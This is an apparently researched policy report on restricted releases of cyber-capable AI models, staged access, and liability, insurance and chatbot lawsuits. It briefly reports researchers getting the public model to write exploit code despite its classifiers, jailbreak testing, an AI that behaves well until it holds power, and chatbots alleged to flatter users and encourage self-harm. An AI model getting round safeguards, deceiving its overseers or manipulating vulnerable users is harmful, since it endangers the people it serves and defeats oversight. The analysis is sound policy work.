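Restricting Mythos Preview was a smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than it looks. The company gave up whatever the public would have paid for the model. It also backed the project with $100 million in usage credits, according to Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*. At Anthropic's average margin in the first half of 2026, that much usage costs about $15 million to serve. In return, the company gained close working relations with some of the world's largest software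 buyers. Restriction may also have suited Anthropic because it was short of computing capacity. When it released a public version in June, it planned to remove that version from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks because it could not predict demand. None of this means that the stated reason for the restriction was false.

The benefits were real but hard to measure. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. But a flaw remains dangerous until somebody fixes it and users install the fix, and Anthropic acknowledges that checking, disclosing and patching had become the bottleneck. The number of flaws fixed would therefore be better evidence of protection than the number found.

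Coverage was also narrow. On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care, but estimated in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands would probably need the most advanced tools. R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argues that banks, hospitals and utilities remain vulnerable while they wait for access. Aspen Digital objects that no single company can see everything that needs protection, and that a company choosing early users privately can also decide who gets ahead in the market. OpenAI set up a broader programme for its GPT-5.4-Cyber model, with several tiers of access for verified defenders. Lawfare finds that neither company had a concrete plan for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most.

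How long a head start lasts depends on how soon others get similar models. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones, and notes that attackers might also steal a model or get unauthorised access to one. CSIS's *Who Pays?* mentions reports of unauthorised use of Mythos despite the restrictions.

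Commey derives the probability that a defender finishes its protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

*P* = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window in years. If protection takes five months on average (μ = 2.5), attackers need about a year (λ = 0.95) and the window is one year, *P* is 70%. If protection takes two years (μ = 0.5) and attackers need three months (λ = 4), *P* is 11%, and even an endless window would barely raise it, so a long head start can be of little use when patching is slow.

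### One model with two sets of safeguards

On June 9, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two versions. The public got Fable 5, which has strict safeguards, and the Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch.

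In Fable, classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the effect varies widely between users. A biologist would get the older model for most professional questions, while someone drafting contracts would hardly notice. An external programme that paid people to find weaknesses produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, in over 1,000 hours of testing. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief trial.

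The split let Anthropic sell the model's general abilities while withholding most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic priced both versions at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, less than half of what it had charged for Mythos Preview. It also began storing all traffic on these models for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests. Businesses with confidential data disliked this, and Anthropic said the policy hurt its relations with customers.

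The government issued its order three days after the launch, following a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, attackers lost little capability when Fable was suspended. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier for the restored service. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts more harmless programming work.

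The government also influenced OpenAI's choice that month. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that, after a government request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers.

Customers have since pushed Anthropic towards lower prices and less intrusive safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presents the September version as a response to complaints about price, data retention and safeguards, and estimates that typical work costs 25% less. In November, Fable 5.2 cut the price to $8 and $40. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a planned system that will run safety monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, so Anthropic won't need to keep a copy. Mythos, the restricted version with safeguards lifted, still goes only to vetted security teams and life scientists, but it costs the same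 as Fable. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the public now loses very little for most scientific work, at least as this test measures it.

### When a head start is worth the delay

A better model helps both attackers and defenders, but *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order of access matters because defenders' work takes longer. An attacker has to find a flaw and write code that exploits it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it.

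Suppose each of these steps has a half chance of succeeding in any given week, except shipping, which always takes one week. The attacker is ready after four weeks on average, and the defender ships after seven. If a better model makes every step succeed at the first attempt, the attacker needs two weeks and the defender four, so the attacker still finishes first. If only the defender has the better model, both need four weeks on average. In the full game, Landolt and colleagues find that giving defenders early access is best for both the defenders and the developer. They took their estimates of the models' abilities from a panel of language models, so this result depends on how accurate those estimates are.

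*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), an economic model published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, adds the question of who pays for a breach. It models a bank and an attacker that both search the bank's software for unknown vulnerabilities. The bank repairs each one it finds, while the attacker needs only one to cause a breach. The bank gets access to the AI model before the attacker does, during a defensive window. Liability determines how much of the harm the bank must pay for, and therefore how hard it works during that window. The policy results hold when the bank's initial exposure is small enough.

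An attacker who expects the bank to repair its software quickly has a reason to hurry, so full liability may not be best, even though it makes the bank take all the harm into account. The following invented figures give the chance of a breach that does $100 million of damage.

| | Bank spends $5m on repairs | Bank spends $9m on repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker keeps its usual pace | 10% | 4% |
| Attacker hurries | 14% | 7% |

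Assume the attacker hurries only when it expects the bank to spend $9 million on repairs. A bank that is liable for half the damage spends $5 million, because spending $9 million would raise its own total cost from $10 million to $11 million. The total cost to society, including repairs and expected damage, is then $15 million. A bank that is liable for all the damage spends $9 million, so the attacker hurries and the total cost to society rises to $16 million. Partial liability is better here because the extra $4 million of repairs prevents only $3 million of expected damage.

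Now suppose the bank can make its repairs while the attacker has no access to the model. The attacker cannot hurry, the larger effort reduces the chance of a breach to 4%, and the total falls to $13 million. This is why Gans finds that the best level of liability is at least as high for longer windows as for shorter ones, and that full liability is best when the window is long enough.

Delay also makes everybody else wait for a useful product. A simpler calculation, which leaves out liability, shows how immediate release, staged access and withholding can each be the right decision. Suppose a model will be useful for two years, public access is worth $10 million a month, and immediate release would cause $100 million of expected harm. Each month of repairs removes a fifth of the remaining harm. The first month of waiting prevents $20 million of harm and the fourth about $10.2 million, but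 the fifth prevents only $8.2 million, so the best choice is four months of staged access before public release. If public access were worth $25 million a month, immediate release would be better. If the expected harm were $1 billion and repairs removed only 1% of it a month, the developer should withhold the model for its whole useful life.

Gans likewise finds that withholding, staged access or immediate release can each be best when a policymaker chooses the window and the level of liability together. The more valuable broad access is, the stronger the case for a short window, which can justify weaker liability. When models make both sides better at finding flaws, staged access is the better choice in more situations, but the window does not necessarily need to be longer, presumably because the bank also finishes its repairs faster.

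The bank in this model always gets early access, which most organisations did not have in April 2026. A hospital outside Glasswing could not use Mythos Preview during the window, and would have benefited only from repairs the partners made to software it also ran.

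## How liability is meant to make developers careful, and where it fails

In Gans's model, a bank repairs its software because it has to pay for part of the damage from a breach. Liability can give an AI developer the same kind of reason to be careful. The theory works well for ordinary accidents but has problems when applied to the disasters that most worry writers on AI risk.

### How much care is enough

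Care costs money, so beyond some point more of it is wasteful. Let *x* be what a developer spends on safeguards, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident and *H* the harm an accident would do. The total cost to society is

*C* = *x* + *p*(*x*)*H*

The total is lowest where −*p*′(*x*)*H* = 1, meaning the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. A developer that must pay for all of *H* faces the same total and so picks the same *x*. Suppose an accident would cause $1 billion of harm, and each $4 million spent on safeguards halves the chance of an accident.

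| Spending on safeguards | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4% | $40m | $40m |
| $4m | 2% | $20m | $24m |
| $8m | 1% | $10m | $18m |
| $12m | 0.5% | $5m | $17m |
| $16m | 0.25% | $2.5m | $18.5m |

Raising safety spending from $8 million to $12 million is worth it because the extra $4 million prevents $5 million of expected harm. Raising it to $16 million costs another $4 million but prevents only $2.5 million more.

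Under strict liability the developer pays for every accident, so it spends $12 million. Under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A test that goes back to the American judge Learned Hand counts a precaution as part of reasonable care if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. A court that applied this test perfectly would require $12 million of safeguards here. A developer that spent $12 million would owe nothing after an accident, while one that spent $8 million would also face $10 million in expected damages. The developer would therefore spend $12 million under this rule too.

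The remaining $5 million of expected harm falls on the victims under negligence and on the developer under strict liability. Suppose the model would earn $14 million before these costs. The developer would make $2 million under negligence and release the model, but under strict liability it would lose $3 million, so it would not release it. Society is better off without the model if it has no other benefits.

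Negligence is also harder for a court to apply, because the court has to work out what safeguards were available and what they would have prevented. In practice courts look largely at what the rest of the industry does. If most developers spend $8 million on safeguards, one that does the same will probably owe nothing and has no reason to spend more. But a court can still find an entire industry careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites an American ruling from 1932 against a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost. A court could reason this way about AI safeguards if it had the evidence, but developers keep much of that evidence to themselves. Strict liability avoids part of this difficulty, because the victim has to prove only that the system caused the harm.

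### A harm larger than the company

A company cannot lose more than it has. If its assets are *A*, it chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*H*, *A*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident and *H* is the harm the accident would cause. It therefore ignores any harm above *A*. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it causes.

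Dean Ball, who worked on the US government's AI Action Plan and has since joined OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*), illustrated the problem with a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage. In his example, quoted in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026), the attacker used a model from Anthropic, then worth $800 billion. Suppose the chance of this is 0.1%. The expected harm is $5 billion, so a $2 billion safeguard that removed the risk would leave society $3 billion better off. But Anthropic can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $0.8 billion, and it would refuse to pay for the safeguard. By June 2026 the company was worth $965 billion (Bloomberg, *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters*, 2026). It would have to be worth $2 trillion before the safeguard paid for itself.

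Ball concludes that companies have little incentive to avoid such catastrophes. Baker thinks this overstates the case. He puts the most that such a company could lose at $400 billion, since a bill that size would already bankrupt it, and the chance of the attack at 1 in 10,000. The company's expected loss is then $40 million, 92% less than society's expected loss of $500 million. Its spending on safeguards falls by less, because the first safeguards usually do the most good. In Baker's calculation, the company spends $13.3 million, which is 62% less than the $35.2 million that would be best for society.

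In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurer, doubts that this is the main problem at large developers. Trout finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a bill of $20 billion, which is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Trout also thinks that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This is compatible with Ball's argument, because a company that can pay $20 billion may still be far from able to pay $5 trillion. Trout adds that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail, so a developer may expect public money to cover some of the damage.

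### Harms that courts cannot trace or compensate

A developer also avoids paying damages when nobody can show that its model caused the harm. A victim generally has to prove that the harm would probably not have happened without the model. Suppose that 3% of criminal groups could carry out a certain attack unaided, and 5% could with a model's help. If they all use the model, two in every five successful attacks happen only because of its help. But any given attack would probably have happened anyway, so the victims may lose every lawsuit.

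Tracing harm is even harder when agents from several developers interact. Kierans and colleagues point to nuclear law, under which a plant's operator remains liable for what third parties do if its security was inadequate, and think AI companies should bear similar responsibility for misuse. Under such a rule, a developer with inadequate security could not avoid liability by blaming the criminal, but a court would still have to establish whose model the criminal used. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours liability as the main tool of AI governance, concedes in a blog post for LawAI that liability cannot address some effects at all. If one company's advance leads its rivals to hurry and take less care, courts cannot sensibly hold the first company liable for what the rivals do.

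Some harms are too large for anyone to compensate. Lawfare puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at an estimated $125 billion and the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion. A few of the largest developers might survive paying for damage on the scale of the hurricane, but none could pay for the pandemic. The host of AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) also pointed out to Weil that it is too late to sue if an AI system destroys the world.

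### How competition changes the effect of liability

When a product's dangers fall on buyers who can see them, competition gives developers some of the incentive to be careful that liability would. To win customers from one another, rivals selling close substitutes may even spend more on safety than it is worth. People who don't buy the product have no such influence. Trout finds in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that liability matters much more for accidents that hurt these people, and that competition can weaken its effect.

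Liability can fail to make developers invest in safety research, partly because the developer that does the research bears the upfront cost and rivals can copy the results. Suppose a new method costs $60 million to develop and would prevent $100 million of expected damages across the industry. A single developer serving the whole market would pay for it, but if five equal developers share the market, each would save only $20 million and none would pay for it alone. The evidence from other industries is thin. One study found that firms in more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, but later work contradicted it.

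Competition also affects how much care a developer takes. A developer that mostly fears ruinous damages may take more care than society needs, because bankruptcy would cost its owners their future profits as well as their present assets. But if it mostly fears falling behind, as Trout thinks many AI startups do, it may take even less care than its limited assets would predict. If a month of extra testing raises the chance that a startup runs out of money by one percentage point, and removes a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would bankrupt it, the testing adds ten times as much risk of ruin for the owners as it removes.

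### Punitive damages for near misses

Nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe, so Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes collecting them beforehand, through punitive damages for near misses. A court awards punitive damages on top of the victim's actual loss, and a near miss is a case where a system does limited harm but could easily have done far more. In an example from Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, a drug company's AI system reveals its misalignment before it can do catastrophic damage. Ordinary damages would compensate the people it hurt but would not cover the risk that the developer and the drug company had imposed on everyone else.

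On Ball's figures, society's expected loss is $5 billion and the company's is $0.8 billion, so the company ignores $4.2 billion of expected loss. If a near miss has a 5% chance of happening, punitive damages of $84 billion make up the difference, since 5% of $84 billion is $4.2 billion. The company could pay that, and it would now buy the $2 billion safeguard. But if a near miss has only a 0.3% chance, the award would have to be $1.4 trillion, which the company doesn't have. In this example, punitive damages close the whole gap only if near misses are more than five times as likely as the catastrophe.

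If an AI system behaved well until it had real power, as MIRI fears, there would be no small case to bring to court beforehand. Weil accepts that liability handles such risks badly.

Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without reducing the catastrophic risk, for example by training away small, visible misbehaviour. Weil replies, in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that the size of the award should depend heavily on how far preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk. That seems the right principle, but a court would have to make two very difficult estimates to apply it. If the court put the chance of Ball's cyberattack at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the award would fall from $84 billion to $8.4 billion, and experts disagree by more than a factor of ten.

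The proposal would also require changing US law, which Weil says makes victims prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages.

### What compulsory insurance could add

Weil's plan also includes compulsory insurance, with requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Insurance can make a company pay regularly for a risk that it could never pay for all at once. Suppose a startup has $50 million in assets and a 2% chance of doing $500 million of harm. A $3 million safeguard would cut the chance to 0.5%, reducing the expected harm to society by $7.5 million. But the startup can lose only its $50 million, so the safeguard reduces its own expected losses by just $0.75 million, and it won't buy it. If the law makes the startup insure the full $500 million, and the insurer charges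 exactly what it expects to pay out, the safeguard reduces the premium from $10 million to $2.5 million, so the startup will buy it.

Insurance gives a startup a reason to add a safeguard only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is there. Otherwise the premium is the same with or without it, and the startup has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance, because the insurer pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard.

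In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout reviews many industries to find out when insurance makes companies more careful. It seems to have done so for oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but sometimes seems to have made companies less careful about routine pollution. Insurers make the most effort to reduce risk when one policy could cost them more than about $100 million and they have few clients to watch. It also helps if they specialise in one industry or are owned by their clients. American Nuclear Insurers, for instance, employs engineers, inspects power plants and sets premiums partly by what it finds. But it was already insuring operators when the Three Mile Island reactor had its accident in 1979. The industry's own inspection institute and an insurer owned by the operators came only afterwards.

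An insurer can also save money by defeating claims instead of preventing harm. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who helped clients hide damaging information. Strict liability gives insurers fewer grounds to contest claims, which makes prevention the better investment. Under negligence, an insurer that covered the entire AI industry might even prefer low safety standards, since courts use those standards to judge whether a developer was careless.

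For these reasons Trout wants a narrow requirement that only the few frontier developers insure against named catastrophes, for perhaps $2 billion or more each. They could not use their own insurance subsidiaries. Insurers would probably not willingly offer much more than $500 million, so the developers would have to form a jointly owned insurer, or the government would have to make existing insurers pool the risk. Trout expects little from a broad requirement with limits of around $100 million.

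In Ball's example, even $20 billion of insurance cover would give the developer little reason to buy the $2 billion safeguard. With a 0.1% chance of a full payout, the fair premium is only $20 million. The insurer's expected payout is also $20 million, so it has no reason to insist on the safeguard either. Insurers might still demand cheaper precautions, such as better security for the weights, which could also reduce the chance of much larger disasters.

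For harms that insurers cannot cover, Trout (2024) proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each training run above a certain size. The fee would reflect the risk, and Trout recommends calculating the fee from the computing power used. This would discourage the largest runs, but if the fee depended on computing power alone, developers with better safeguards would pay no less.

### What insurers cover now

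Until recently, many insurers covered AI by accident because their policies didn't mention it. A general policy might pay when a chatbot defamed someone, for example. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) says that many policies still cover losses such as discrimination by a hiring tool or a crash by a self-driving car. But insurers have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026, an organisation that drafts standard policy language for American insurers introduced optional clauses that exclude injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that such exclusions will spread to most kinds of business insurance. AIG, WR Berkley and Great American have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do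 so.

Other companies sell cover made for AI. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that the specialist insurer Armilla tests a model for vulnerabilities and checks how the client manages risk before agreeing to cover it. Armilla avoids anything to do with medical diagnosis or mental health. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re insures both the companies that design models and those that use them, for up to $50 million. An insurer's testing works as an outside audit, which regulators and investors value even when the policy is small. The biggest developers would like to buy billions of dollars of cover, but George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that cover on this scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

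The shortage of insurance has more to do with whether losses happen together than with their average size. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the clients use the same AI model and fail together, the average is still $10 million, but one year in a hundred the insurer must pay $1 billion. AI Central's *The coverage gap* quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company. A fault in a widely used model would be harder to absorb because it could lead to thousands of claims at once.

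### Making rivals pay

A developer may be too small to pay for a catastrophe it causes. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes that all other frontier developers cover whatever damages it cannot pay, in proportion to how risky each of them is. Friedman calls this shared residual liability and takes the idea from the associations through which American insurers cover the obligations of an insurer that fails.

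If the rivals in Ball's example could pay another $3 trillion between them, they would have $3 billion at stake in addition to the company's $0.8 billion. The combined $3.8 billion would justify the $2 billion safeguard, and the rivals would gain by contributing the missing $1.2 billion. They would also have reason to watch the company, share safety techniques with it and perhaps set up a joint insurer.

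Each rival would still prefer the others to contribute, and developers that hide their methods from competitors are hard to monitor. Another problem is that Friedman's suggested risk formula, based on computing power and AI revenue, would make a large, careful company pay more than a small, reckless one.

Since 1975, American nuclear operators have had to cover one another's losses from major accidents, with payment due only after an accident happens. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, they still set up no effective system for policing one another until after Three Mile Island. Companies may find it easy to ignore even a very large liability when payment seems distant.

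### Testing before release

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, give a reason that charging for harm can fail even when the developer could pay. In their model, a tax equal to the actual harm works perfectly if the developer and regulator agree about the risk. But a developer that sincerely underestimates the risk will release its AI system anyway, and the tax is charged only after the harm has happened.

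The regulator could instead tax the expected harm in advance, using its own estimate. A high enough tax would stop a release, but a tax can't produce the right amount of testing, because more optimistic developers expect more from a trial and want a larger one. The regulator would have to charge optimists more, but it can't see what developers believe, and they would all pretend to be pessimists. A single rate makes some trials too large and others too small.

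Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer a rule with two stages. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows immediate release. Otherwise it limits the developer to a trial with a fixed number of users, and decides from the results whether to approve a general release or order the model withdrawn. The best size for the trial is

*T* = κ(αΛ*N*/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

up to a maximum of κ, the smallest trial that is certain to reveal something. *N* is the whole population, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how much the chance of learning something depends on the trial's size. Λ compares what the information is expected to be worth later with what each extra user costs society now. With *N* = 10 million, κ = 1 million, α = 0.5 and Λ = 0.1, the trial should have 250,000 users. A developer that put Λ at 0.2 would want a million. The limit holds it to 250,000, and the regulator never needs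 to know what it believes.

The rule also works when developers have limited assets, because it doesn't depend on anyone paying damages. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview as evidence that trials of this kind are realistic.

Their result assumes that the regulator's beliefs are correct. If the developer knows more and the regulator is too fearful, the rule will block useful models. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that liability performs well when developers are much better informed, disagreement is limited and courts can enforce damages. The second stage also requires the regulator to be able to reverse a release. It cannot reverse the release of open weights, so it has to approve or forbid those models at the start.

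A trial may also miss the dangers that matter most. If one user in a million would use an AI system for a serious attack, a trial with 250,000 users has only about a 22% chance of including such a person. And the economic model assumes that harm grows with the number of users, but a single trial user who made a dangerous virus could harm everybody.

### What liability costs in useful products

Liability can stop even products whose benefits exceed their harms, because a developer doesn't collect everything its customers gain. Suppose a model would earn its developer $100 million, give customers another $60 million of value, and do $130 million of expected harm. Society would gain $30 million from the release, but a fully liable developer would lose $30 million and so wouldn't release the model. Guerreiro and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the developer can charge users everything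 the product is worth to them. Companies rarely can, especially when competition keeps prices low.

Insurance can add to the difficulty if companies can't get it. In the early days of nuclear power, nobody would insure a plant, so Congress capped the industry's liability in 1957. The American market for liability insurance virtually collapsed in the 1970s and 1980s. The insurer Armilla avoids medical and mental health applications. If other insurers do the same, small companies may stay out of those fields even where AI would help patients.

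Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews research finding that more liability does not always reduce innovation and sometimes has little effect on product safety. If the same holds for AI, strict liability for every bad answer from a chatbot would be hard to justify, especially since customers who get bad answers can switch to another product.

The case for strict liability is stronger for catastrophes that hit outsiders, who have no such choice. Trout favours it for a narrow set of these catastrophes, with damages capped so that insurers can cover them. A cap recreates the judgment-proof problem in law, because the company doesn't pay for harm above it. In a disaster on the scale of Ball's cyberattack, though, the company's assets would limit what it could pay anyway.

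## What lawsuits and liability statutes have changed

US courts have not settled whether strict liability applies to chatbots. Families began suing chatbot companies in 2024, first over suicides and later over killings. None of the main cases had reached a verdict by early December 2026, so the record consists of allegations, settlements and preliminary rulings. Legislators have passed new rules and companies have changed their products, though not always because of the lawsuits.

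### Four unsettled questions

In most US states, a company that sells a defective product can be strictly liable for injuries, while a company that provides a service is usually liable only if it was careless. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) argues that this defense would decide the cases if a court accepted it. That probably overstates the defense's importance, because a California judge ruled that social media platforms were not products but still let negligence claims against them continue. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, as SCOCAblog's *The Platform Is the Product* reports.

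Companies may also rely on Section 230, a 1996 federal law under which an online service is not treated as the publisher of information someone else provided. It protects a forum from lawsuits over its users' posts. But a chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer may count as their source. Houston Harbaugh's *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters* predicts that developers will try this defence anyway, while National Law Review describes it as very unlikely to succeed.

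The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and the right to receive it, and courts have often dismissed lawsuits that blamed a game or film for violence. It is unclear whether text counts as speech when no person chose the words.

Finally, courts must decide when a chatbot's design is defective. In California, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Suppose a chatbot that ended every conversation about suicide would prevent ten deaths a year but cut off 200,000 people who were safely talking through their grief. Under the second test, a jury would have to decide whether the existing design was worth its risks. Google argued in May 2026 that product liability does not suit chatbots' changing outputs, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).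 But plaintiffs have concentrated on features that stay the same from one conversation to the next, such as memory or the lack of an age check.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.ai is an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and the app's developer, Character Technologies, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports her allegation that the company did not alert her or offer help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

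On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then provide a remedy, so Conway did not rule on whether the app had caused the death. She held that Character.ai was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas its chatbots expressed. Garcia could therefore sue over the lack of age checks and the chatbots' human mannerisms.

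Lawyers have since described this ruling differently. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the ruling left open whether the app is a product, while Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* says the court treated it as one. The ruling's text supports Bloomberg Government's description, within the limit Conway set, but other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

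Conway also said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The defendants had compared it to video games without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, criticises her analysis as cursory. The ruling did not address Section 230.

The claims against Google also survived. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied technology and computing power that Character.ai needed to work, and Conway accepted that this could make Google liable as a component manufacturer. A large company that supports a risky startup may therefore have to help pay for the startup's accidents. The case settled before any court ruled on the merits, so no appeals court has reviewed Conway's reasoning.

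### Raine and the coordinated cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and drew him away from his family. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had advised him to seek help more than 100 times. It also suggested that Section 230 barred the claims. Even if ChatGPT gave that advice, a jury might find the rest of its behaviour unsafe.

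In February 2026, a judge grouped *Raine* with 11 other cases. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) shows that OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order paused further challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over, but did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective. The lawyers who requested coordination described eight cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of these concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

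The lawyers allege that ChatGPT fostered dependence by remembering intimate details, imitating human empathy, prolonging conversations and flattering its users. The flattery may have come from training on user ratings, but under strict liability the plaintiffs would not have to prove that OpenAI intended it. They would still have to show that the design caused the harm, which is difficult if the user was already ill.

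One of the grouped cases concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself. His estate also sued OpenAI, in federal court, and a judge ruled on April 13, 2026 that both cases could continue. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that the allegations differed enough to justify separate cases. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

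In a lawsuit from October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan use OpenAI's response to copyright claims as evidence against the company. Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her parents compare two of OpenAI's published rules for its models. Users could not override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on medical advice had less authority. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the safeguard their daughter needed. The comparison is good, although a ban on medication advice would also stop answers that help people take their medicine correctly. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model.

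### Harm to people who never used the chatbot

The Florida State University cases test whether a developer owes a duty to third parties. A gunman killed two people and wounded six on the campus in April 2025. The family of Tiru Chabba, one of those killed, filed the first lawsuit in May 2026. The family alleges that ChatGPT explained how to operate weapons, advised when the campus would be busiest and encouraged the accused man's delusions (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). He has pleaded not guilty.

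OpenAI replies that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available and did not encourage a crime. It has argued in court that it could not have known what the man planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also says that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A victim's widow argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). On November 25, OpenAI was still asking the court to dismiss the plaintiffs' amended claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

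OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it could not have known in the case of the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, because its staff had flagged the attacker's account. The company did not alert the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April, and seven families sued that month. If courts hold companies liable only for what they knew, companies may have a reason to monitor less. A rule that also covered what they should have known would remove that reason, but would push developers to read more private conversations.

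### The states' lawsuits

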